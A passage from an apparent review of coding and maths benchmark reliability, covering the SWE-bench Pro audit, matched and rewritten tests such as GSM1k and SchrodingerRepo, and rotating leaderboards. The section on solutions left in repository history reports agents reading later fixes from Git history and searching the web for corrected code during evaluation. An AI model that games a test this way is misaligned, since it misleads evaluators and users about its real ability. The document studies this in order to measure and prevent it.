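Models scored lower on the commercial part. With the original limits, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on it and 22.7% on the public part. Scale Labs presents such gaps as a sign that private code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation. But the two parts come from different codebases, so the commercial tasks may simply be harder. The held-out part would allow a better comparison because Scale AI designed it to mirror the public one.

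OpenAI had run its contamination probe on Pro before recommending it, and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. No model reproduced a complete patch. This is some evidence that the models had seen less of Pro, but Pro's patches are also longer. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas nearly a third of Verified's change one or two lines. The MATH experiments showed that a model is much less likely to recite a long solution in full than a short one, even if it saw both equally often.

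Memorisation remained a problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the small print of two model launches. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted that developers had seen evidence of memorisation on Pro's public tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

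### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that top scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from different kinds of run. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on its medium reasoning setting, with limits of 50 steps and $2. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own result for Claude Mythos 5, as a table from R&D World (2026) shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 43.6% with no cost limit in the paper by Deng and colleagues. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57. That is still very fast, but more than a third of the apparent progress was available from the start by lifting the limits.

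### Two reviews of the same tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them separate details a careful programmer could infer from those nobody could know. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public part.

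In the second, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults were overly strict tests, tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, descriptions that left out requirements, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, a mismatch that SWE-bench Pro's human-written requirements were meant to prevent.

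The engineers reported tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the public part, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so correcting every task would not necessarily raise a model's score.

Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find faults that the filter had missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks would have helped to estimate how many it missed, and would also have shown how readily reviewers call an ordinary task broken. Ganhotra's main complaint is that OpenAI did not publish its label for each task. Without those labels, nobody else can check the decisions or remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Outside checking would be particularly useful because OpenAI was judging a test on which its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, well behind Anthropic's best model.

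Scale AI appears not to have replied publicly. In late October 2026 its page for Pro still described the benchmark as contamination-resistant by design and did not mention the audit. The highest score on the page's leaderboard, which did not include Mythos 5, was 61.5%.

### Solutions left in the repository history

Another fault in Pro let models look up the original fix while attempting a task, even if the fix wasn't in their training data. Pro's containers included the code's history in Git, a system programmers use to save successive versions of their code, and that history contained versions saved after the one the model starts from.

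CAIS published records of agents doing this, and of agents searching the internet for the corrected code. To prevent both, it hides the original history, gives the model a new one with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks access to GitHub. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways to reach the answers.

In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the later history from Pro's public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same fault in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the set-up software had removed later history for Python projects but not for other languages. Its task descriptions contained reference numbers that agents could use to find the fix. After the researchers removed the history, none of the eight models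 scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

Evaluators already knew how to prevent this. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs the older benchmark, the research group deletes all history after the original problem report and blocks network access. A published Pro score may include the gain unless the developer took similar precautions. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the history.

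Contamination here means exposure in training, so reading a fix during the test is a separate problem. It can happen even with a private codebase, if the container includes later versions of the code. This problem is much easier to repair than exposure in training, since the evaluator can delete the history and run the same tasks again.

### Separating exposure from faulty tasks

OpenAI dropped Verified because of both contamination and faulty tests, but withdrew its support for Pro because of faulty tasks, so the rejection of Pro is not evidence that copyleft licences failed. The few cases that the February probe found and the later notes about memorisation are better evidence on whether the licences worked. They suggest that the licences did not keep every task out of training, but they don't show whether the licences reduced exposure.

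Neither audit provides a corrected score. Unfair tests push scores down, while exposure, readable history and incomplete tests push them up, and the relative size of these effects probably differs between models. A count of passes shows that these effects overlap. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of those could be tasks whose tests check too little, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks that the review considered too strict, incomplete or misleading. With the engineers' larger count, that minimum rises to 36.

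Memory could explain those passes, as with the `edit_only` parameter, but so could later versions in the history or a good guess based on naming conventions in the surrounding code. Some of the tasks may also be fairer than the reviewers thought. An evaluator could check by deleting the history, repairing the descriptions and running the same tasks again. If a model had passed only because it remembered an unstated detail, repairing the description would help its competitors but not that model.

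### ExpertCrowd-SWE

In its July audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which the freelance network Toptal released in November 2026, follows that approach. It has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Toptal published 24 of them and keeps the other 76 private.

The task authors are engineers who know the codebases well. The "unfamiliar codebases" in the paper's full title are unfamiliar only to the AI agents, and even that is doubtful because, as Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge, the projects are public and their code is probably in the models' training data. The change that each task requires should be new, however. Task authors may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public, and they write their own reference solution and keep it unpublished. Most tasks start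 from versions of the code saved in August or September 2026, and the models' runs took place in early October.

Thirty-nine engineers contributed to writing the tasks, but the final 100 came from only 17 of them. Each author submitted a draft with a description and a grading plan, and could start building the task only after a reviewer had approved it. The author then ran a strong model on the task five times. A senior engineer checked the finished task and returned it for revision if it was not good enough. Reasons for rejection included untested reference solutions and weak or broken graders.

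The graders give partial credit. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w* and a score *c* between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The score for an attempt is normally

Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Some criteria are "blockers", and failing one caps the score below full credit. An attempt that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 scores 0.60. Some tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, and failing one sets the score to zero. Partial credit makes weaker models easier to compare. Four of the seven models earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their attempts, but their average scores ranged from 32% to 40%.

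Several checks address the faults found in the earlier benchmarks. The container hides later versions of the code, and it builds only if the reference solution scores exactly 1 and the unchanged code scores 0. For 30 tasks, the authors wrote patches that cheat, such as by editing the tests, and confirmed that the grader rejects them. For 35 tasks, they wrote a different valid solution and confirmed that the grader accepts it. This is the most direct check for overly strict tests, but 65 tasks lack it. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of the graders.

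Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to show which model is better. The small number of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. Repeating the runs on the same tasks would change a model's score by less than 2 points either way, whereas using a different set of 100 similar tasks could change it by 3 to 6 points.

Toptal also chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it can favour faulty tasks over sound ones, as happened with OpenAI's sample of 138 difficult tasks. On the hardest task, which involves adding an export format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be extremely difficult, or its grader may reject good solutions. Running another engineer's independent solution through the grader would help to show which.

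## Checking an old score with a matched or rewritten test

An evaluator can use new test items to estimate how much exposure has inflated scores on an old benchmark. One way is to write a matched test, a new set of items with the same style and difficulty as the old one. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one, and the two are equally hard, the 6-point gap estimates the inflation. The other way is to rewrite the old items, keeping the problems the same but changing the wording, numbers or names that the model may have memorised.

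Both methods depend on keeping the difficulty constant, because the gap has three parts:

old score − new score = inflation + extra difficulty of the new items + chance.

An evaluator can estimate how much harder the new test is by giving both tests to people, or to a model that cannot have seen either. If that model scores 2 points lower on the new test and the suspected model scores 6 points lower, about 4 points of the suspected model's old score are inflation, assuming that the extra difficulty affects both models equally.

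### How Scale AI matched GSM8K

OpenAI published the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a matched test for GSM8K inspired by an earlier replication of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. The problems could use only basic arithmetic, the answer had to be a positive whole number, and the writers could not use language models. The team estimated the mix of step counts in GSM8K from the calculations marked in its solutions, and asked for the same mix in the new problems. They warn that step count is only a rough guide to difficulty.

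The writers produced 2,108 drafts. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. That left 1,419, of which 1,375 passed a final quality audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K. Models often do worse with larger numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match GSM8K's answer sizes, leaving 1,205. Scale AI paid the annotators about $180,000, including for the checks on difficulty, or roughly $150 per finished problem.

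### Were the two tests equally hard?

Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets that also contained four GSM8K problems, and earned a reward when they succeeded. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would average 20% and usually give a result between 17.7% and 22.3%, so the new GSM1k problems look like the old GSM8K ones, though they could still be harder or easier to solve.

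In a more direct check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. Individual results varied by about one problem, so with only 14 people, this difference could easily be chance, and the check could also have missed a 10% difference in how quickly people solve the two kinds of problem.

The team also ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text from before 2021, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This is the right kind of control, but at least one of the models was too weak for it. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and a model that fails almost every problem would score about the same on a somewhat harder test.

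Several capable models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that GSM1k may be slightly easier. If it is, the drops they measured in other models are smaller than they would have been on an equally hard test.

### What GSM1k showed in 2024

The team tested 63 models between April and July 2024. The table gives some of the results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points. The last column shows the gap under another prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

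| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

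With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models dropped by more than the 95% margin of error. Chance alone would produce one or two such drops. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, which is stronger evidence than any single model's result. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

DeepSeek-Math solved 18.7% of GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative prompt, probably because the scorer rejected answers in an unexpected format. The gap between its scores on the old and new tests went from −3.1 to 6.4 points. An evaluator who uses only one prompt could miss a drop of that size.

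A model whose score dropped sharply could still do more than repeat memorised answers. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether memorisation could explain the gaps. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test set,

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

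where *c* is the number of characters and the *x*ᵢ are the tokens. A model that has trained on a text tends to give it a higher value. The rank correlation between this value and the gap was 0.36, so models that found the GSM8K text more predictable tended to drop more, but only loosely.

The exceptions suggest why a model's score gap is only loosely linked to the probability it assigns to the GSM8K test. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback conveyed how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability, but their scores barely dropped on the matched test. Their developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8K problems in it.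 Zhang and colleagues conclude that some gaps have causes other than leaked items, such as training data that resembles the benchmark, or developers keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

They offer two explanations for frontier models' small gaps. The developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The team leans towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

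None of this can be carried over to current models. GSM1k may now be in their training data, since Scale AI committed to publishing it by June 2025. School arithmetic is also too easy to show much of a gap, since a model that solves 98% of the new problems can score at most 2 points higher on the old ones. A matched test for a current frontier model needs harder material, such as the held-out part of SWE-bench Pro.

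### How many new items a comparison needs

Chance affects both scores, because each test is only a sample of the problems its writers could have included. For scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, the 95% margin of error of the gap is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Take the model that scores 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one, and give the tests the sizes of GSM8K and GSM1k:

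1.96 × √( 0.80 × 0.20/1,319 + 0.74 × 0.26/1,205 ) = 0.033.

The gap is 6 points, give or take 3.3, so a real difference of 2.7 to 9.3 points is plausible. With only 200 new items, the margin grows to 6.5 points and the range widens to −0.5 to 12.5, so the real difference could be zero.

About 240 new items would be just enough to distinguish a measured gap of 6 points from zero. But if the real gap is 6 points, chance will make the measured gap smaller about half the time, so 240 items are too few to plan on. For an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point gap, the evaluator needs about 570. Adding new items eventually stops helping, because the old test is also a limited sample. With 1,319 old items, the margin of error on the gap cannot fall below 2.2 points.

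The formula accounts only for chance. If the new test is 2 points harder than the old one, the plausible range for inflation in the first example is 0.7 to 7.3 points instead of 2.7 to 9.3, and adding more items will not reveal the mistake.

### Changing the numbers

Rewriting an old test takes much less work than writing a matched one, because the problems already exist. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. Each template specifies which names and numbers can change, the range for each number, and any conditions, such as that a division must leave no remainder. Software then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-problem test.

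The team tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored well above their average for the new versions on the original problems, which the team suggests may be due to contamination. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B hardly dropped.

Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and argued that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning, partly because scores varied so much between versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 scores differed by more than 12 points. But each version has only 100 problems. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores over 50 versions would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed spread is therefore no larger than a constant error rate would produce.

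Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, responded to the paper with a call for more rigorous analysis. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Because all 50 variants of a problem share most of its difficulty, they do not amount to 50 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore fitted, for each model,

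log-odds of a correct answer = a + u + βV,

where *u* is a separate adjustment for each template, and *V* is 1 for a rewritten problem and 0 for an original. If rewriting has no effect, β is zero. It differed clearly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. That does not clear the other 12, because with just 100 original problems a modest drop is hard to detect.

The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges meant to match. To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem and included the total in the formula. Each extra digit raises this total by about one. For four of the eight models, the remaining effect of rewriting was then too small to distinguish from zero. GSM1k's makers had removed 170 finished problems to avoid the same difficulty.

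The eight models' scores also seem to have dropped for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with the calculations rather than the unfamiliar version of the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old, so the result is useful mainly as a warning about the method.

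### When a rewrite changes the question

The most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 of the template problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of these clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

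In one rejected clause, reviewers reclassify three of a basketball player's 3-point baskets as 2-pointers, which could well change the total. A model that adjusts its answer for this has not necessarily reasoned badly. The re-run has weaknesses, since a language model both wrote and sorted the clauses, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. But a second model kept about three times as many clauses, and the drop disappeared on those too. Anyone who rewrites a test should therefore have people solve a sample of the new items before treating a lower score as evidence that the old one was inflated.

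### Disguising a language

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the rules and uses them to translate further phrases. A model that already knows the language can translate these without working out the rules.

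To prevent this, the team replaced the letters of each language according to rules written for that problem, because swapping letters at random would have made some problems unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. The replacement may swap one pair of vowels for the other but must keep each pair together, or the pattern becomes much harder to find. The team made up to six versions of each problem this way, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked that a sample could still be solved by the same steps.

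The best score fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the disguised ones. The drops were largest for languages with many speakers. Scores on the Japanese and Finnish problems fell by 59 points, averaged over all models. When the team removed the example phrases, so that nobody could solve the problems by reasoning, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right but only 2% of the disguised ones. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples.

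The models do have an advantage on the original problems, but much of the drop in scores comes from losing their familiarity with the languages, so an evaluator would be wrong to attribute all of it to leaked items. Khouja and colleagues tested this with five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, and the disguise lowered scores on them by a similar amount.

To measure how much harder the disguise makes the problems for people, the team also randomly assigned 172 participants to an original or disguised version of one of six problems. Participants given a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same six problems, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, and those of the reasoning models among them fell by 5.8. For the reasoning models, the disguise may only have made the problems harder to read. The comparison is rough, because the trial was too small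 to measure a 5.7-point difference precisely and the six problems were easier than most of the benchmark.

A language model might also do badly on disguised text because its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, divides strange words badly. Forcing one model, Aya-23-35B, to read the text letter by letter did not raise its scores. But it solved fewer than 9% of the original problems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

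### Four ways to disguise a codebase

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied rewriting to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using in February 2026. Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, changes what a coding agent sees while leaving the bug the same. It has four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the description of the problem.
- Level 2 renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing "Query" changes in the same way. Software translates the agent's commands back into the real names before running them.
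- Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves identically.

For levels 3 and 4, the team kept a changed version only if it still passed all the tests that the original code passed and still failed the tests that detect the bug. People also reviewed 100 examples from each level. The changes depend on a random seed, so the agent can get a different version in every run.

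The table gives the percentage of issues solved.

| Model | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

All four levels together lowered scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points on the full set of 500 issues. Gemini's score fell by 14.4 points, but the team ran it only on the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of a leak, so a larger drop was to be expected.

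Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the description had almost none. The agents apparently relied more on familiarity with the project than on recognising the issue. In one Django task, an agent searched for a method by its familiar name and found the faulty code almost at once. With the names changed, it took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. The team broke down the actions of two models by type, and for both, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code.

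### Does the disguise make the task harder?

Misleading names make a codebase harder for anyone to work in, including a programmer who has never seen the original. A programmer could guess from the name "Query", but not from "Ledger", that the code fetches something from a database. Some of the drop could therefore come from the names being less informative rather than the code being less familiar. Longer searches could also lower the score, because each attempt was limited to 250 actions and DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100.

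To test this objection, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that programmers had reported after the model's release, so it could not have trained on the issues or their fixes. If the disguise made tasks harder in general, the model's success rate should have fallen here too, but it solved 17.27% with and without the disguise. The disguise increased the text it had to read by 22% and its actions by 8%, compared with a 76% increase in actions on SWE-bench Verified.

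The control supports the view that familiarity explains most of the drop, but it is small. The model's 17.27% success rate represents only 19 solved issues. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, which here would be four or five issues. Chance successes on other issues could hide a loss of that size. The team ran the control on only one model, which evidently found the newer issues much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the two sets may differ in other ways. A larger set of new issues, with a model that solves half of them, would give stronger evidence.

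### What each method keeps and misses

Matched tests replace the items but keep the format, subject matter and typical solution methods. Any advantage a model has from practising these raises both scores, so the gap between them doesn't show it. In the murder-mystery experiment described earlier, training on half of the MuSR items raised Olmo 3's accuracy by about 20 points on the other half as well. A matched test of new mysteries in the same style would probably have shown almost no gap. A small gap on GSM1k rules out a large effect from memorised items, but the model may still have trained on thousands of similar problems.

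New items can also share a familiar setting with the old ones. If an evaluator wrote new issues for Django, a model that knows the project well would have the same advantage on them as on the old issues, and only disguising the project, as SchrodingerRepo does, would reveal it. That advantage is useful to a company that works with Django, but not to one with private code.

The LeakScale and MuSR experiments showed that a model can keep a gain after the test is rewritten if it has learned a short fact or a solution method. An unchanged score is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't exposed to the original test.

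Rewriting a test gives a more precise comparison than using a matched test of the same size, because the evaluator can compare each item with its own rewritten version. Suppose a model takes a 500-item test and then a rewritten version, where it fails 60 items it had solved and solves 30 it had failed. Its score drops by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Two separate sets of 500 items, with scores of 80% and 74%, would give a margin of about 5.2 points.

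The safest design combines the two methods by rewriting both the old items and new ones that the model cannot have seen. The score drop on the new items measures how much harder the rewriting makes a task, so the evaluator can subtract it from the drop on the old items. SchrodingerRepo's control and the five unpublished linguistics problems are both small versions of this design, with different results. Scores on the new linguistics problems also fell, so subtracting that drop would leave little to attribute to leakage.

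## What is lost when a standard benchmark is dropped

A score of 62% on a new dataset means little without other models' scores for comparison. A standard benchmark comes with years of published scores, and many people have checked its items and reproduced its results. An evaluator who switches to an unfamiliar dataset gives up most of this, and rebuilding it takes time and computing power.

### Baselines and trend lines

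To replace the old baselines, the evaluator has to run earlier models on the new test, which can take a lot of computing time. According to slides from Friday Talks (2025), running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, took 4,200 GPU hours, or about six months on a single graphics processor. According to the same slides, methods for predicting a model's score without running the whole test fail for models better than those used to build the methods, and these better models are usually the ones of most interest.

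Researchers cannot test some baselines on a new benchmark, because developers withdraw old commercial models from service. After that, a published score on an old benchmark may be the only record of how well a model did.

Dropping a benchmark also ends its trend line. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists the company's own results on a benchmark of competitive programming problems. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.4% on it, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.5%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, so the old results remain online but the series won't include later models. Relatively little is lost by ending the series at this point, since scores had less than 10 points left to rise. More can be lost when a benchmark is dropped because of suspected exposure, since scores may still be climbing.

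### Finding errors and repeating results

People who use a popular benchmark also find its mistakes. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that another team found ambiguous problem descriptions in HumanEval and too few automated tests, so some faulty programs passed. That team released a version with more tests, and some models' scores fell by up to 8%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found documented problems in 40 of them, ranging from wrong answers to contamination. The benchmarks with known problems averaged 51.5 months old, and the others 30.9 months. Older benchmarks may be less carefully made, but people have also had longer to find their faults. An obscure dataset may have no known errors only because few people have looked for them.

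If the new test is private, outsiders can't repeat the results either. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when a company owns a secret test and also sells access or advice to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it works. The College Board does this for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The US standards institute NIST comes fairly close with its face recognition test. It runs every vendor's software on the same secret images and publishes detailed reports.

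Publishing a test's design helps readers judge whether it measures the right thing, but doesn't help them find faulty items. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro because it could read them, but nobody outside Scale AI can check the private tasks this way.

### Tests that change every month

Some benchmarks regularly replace or add questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. But two scores published under the same benchmark name may then come from different tests.

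LiveBench tests models on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to replace about a sixth of the benchmark's 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest and the easiest tasks. Removing easy tasks lowers a model's score even if the model has not changed. Over the first two updates, the average score of the models tested throughout fell by about 1.2%. At that rate, a model's score would fall by about 7% over a year.

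The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 from each version to the next, but the versions shared most of their questions. The first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, so 778 of the resulting 1,000 had been there from the start. Comparing two versions with no questions in common would be a much harder test of whether the ranking holds.

White and colleagues rerun the leaderboard's models after each update so that scores within a version stay comparable. To limit the work, they keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models, with about two versions from each family. A model that leaves the leaderboard keeps a score from an old version of the test, so the leaderboard is good for comparing current models but not for tracking progress over years. The categories can also change. *Position* (2026) counts seven, up from six. If the overall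 score is still their average, each category now counts for a seventh of it instead of a sixth.

LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and records when each one appeared in a programming contest, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training cut-off. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did considerably worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode published since November 2023, OpenAI's stated cut-off for the model. A DeepSeek model's score fell for problems published after August 2023. A fair comparison of the two models would use only problems published after November 2023.

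Evaluators need to report a LiveCodeBench score with the time window of the problems used. Problems from different windows may differ in difficulty, which evaluators can check roughly using the contest sites' ratings. In the version Jain and colleagues describe, 24% of all 511 problems were rated hard, compared with 25% of the 349 published from September 2023 onward. However, the ratings have only three levels, so problems could become harder without changing level.

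The supply of recent problems can also run out. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release in July 2026 was still version 6, whose 1,055 problems end in April 2025, so none of them are new to a model with a later training cut-off. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, still used version 6 and selected a "recent time window" to reduce overlap with training data. This works only if the window starts after the cut-off of every model being compared.

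Comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. In June 2025, Vals AI ranked OpenAI's o4 Mini first on LiveCodeBench, with about two thirds of the problems correct. On the company's September 2026 page, the same model scores 82.2% and ranks 55th. Vals AI does not explain the difference, which could come from a newer set of problems or different settings. Claude Fable 5.1 leads o4 Mini by 8 points on the 2026 page, but the gap grows to about 24 points if o4 Mini's 2025 score is used instead.

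*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, uses numbered releases. The tasks, websites, code and system software stay the same within a release, and any correction goes into a new one. The paper advises comparing scores only within the same release. This prevents false comparisons, but every new release starts without baselines.

### The ImageNet replication

The best argument for keeping an old benchmark comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models sort into classes, and by 2019 researchers had been competing on the same test images for almost ten years. Many people suspected that the models had become fitted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They collected the images from the same website and period as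 the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the order barely changed:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
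| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best model's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope was above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models had scored higher because they were fitted to the old test images, the slope would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, with a slope of 1.69. They acknowledge that these results can't rule out a loss from overfitting that was the same size for every model.

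The team thinks the new images were harder. Several workers had judged whether each image showed its class, and the team recorded how many agreed that it did. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than the original score on a test set that matched the original's level of agreement. When the team instead chose the images with the most agreement, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than the original score. All the images had correct labels and came from the same pool. An evaluator who had built only one of these sets could have concluded that the old scores were badly inflated or not inflated at all, depending on which set it was.

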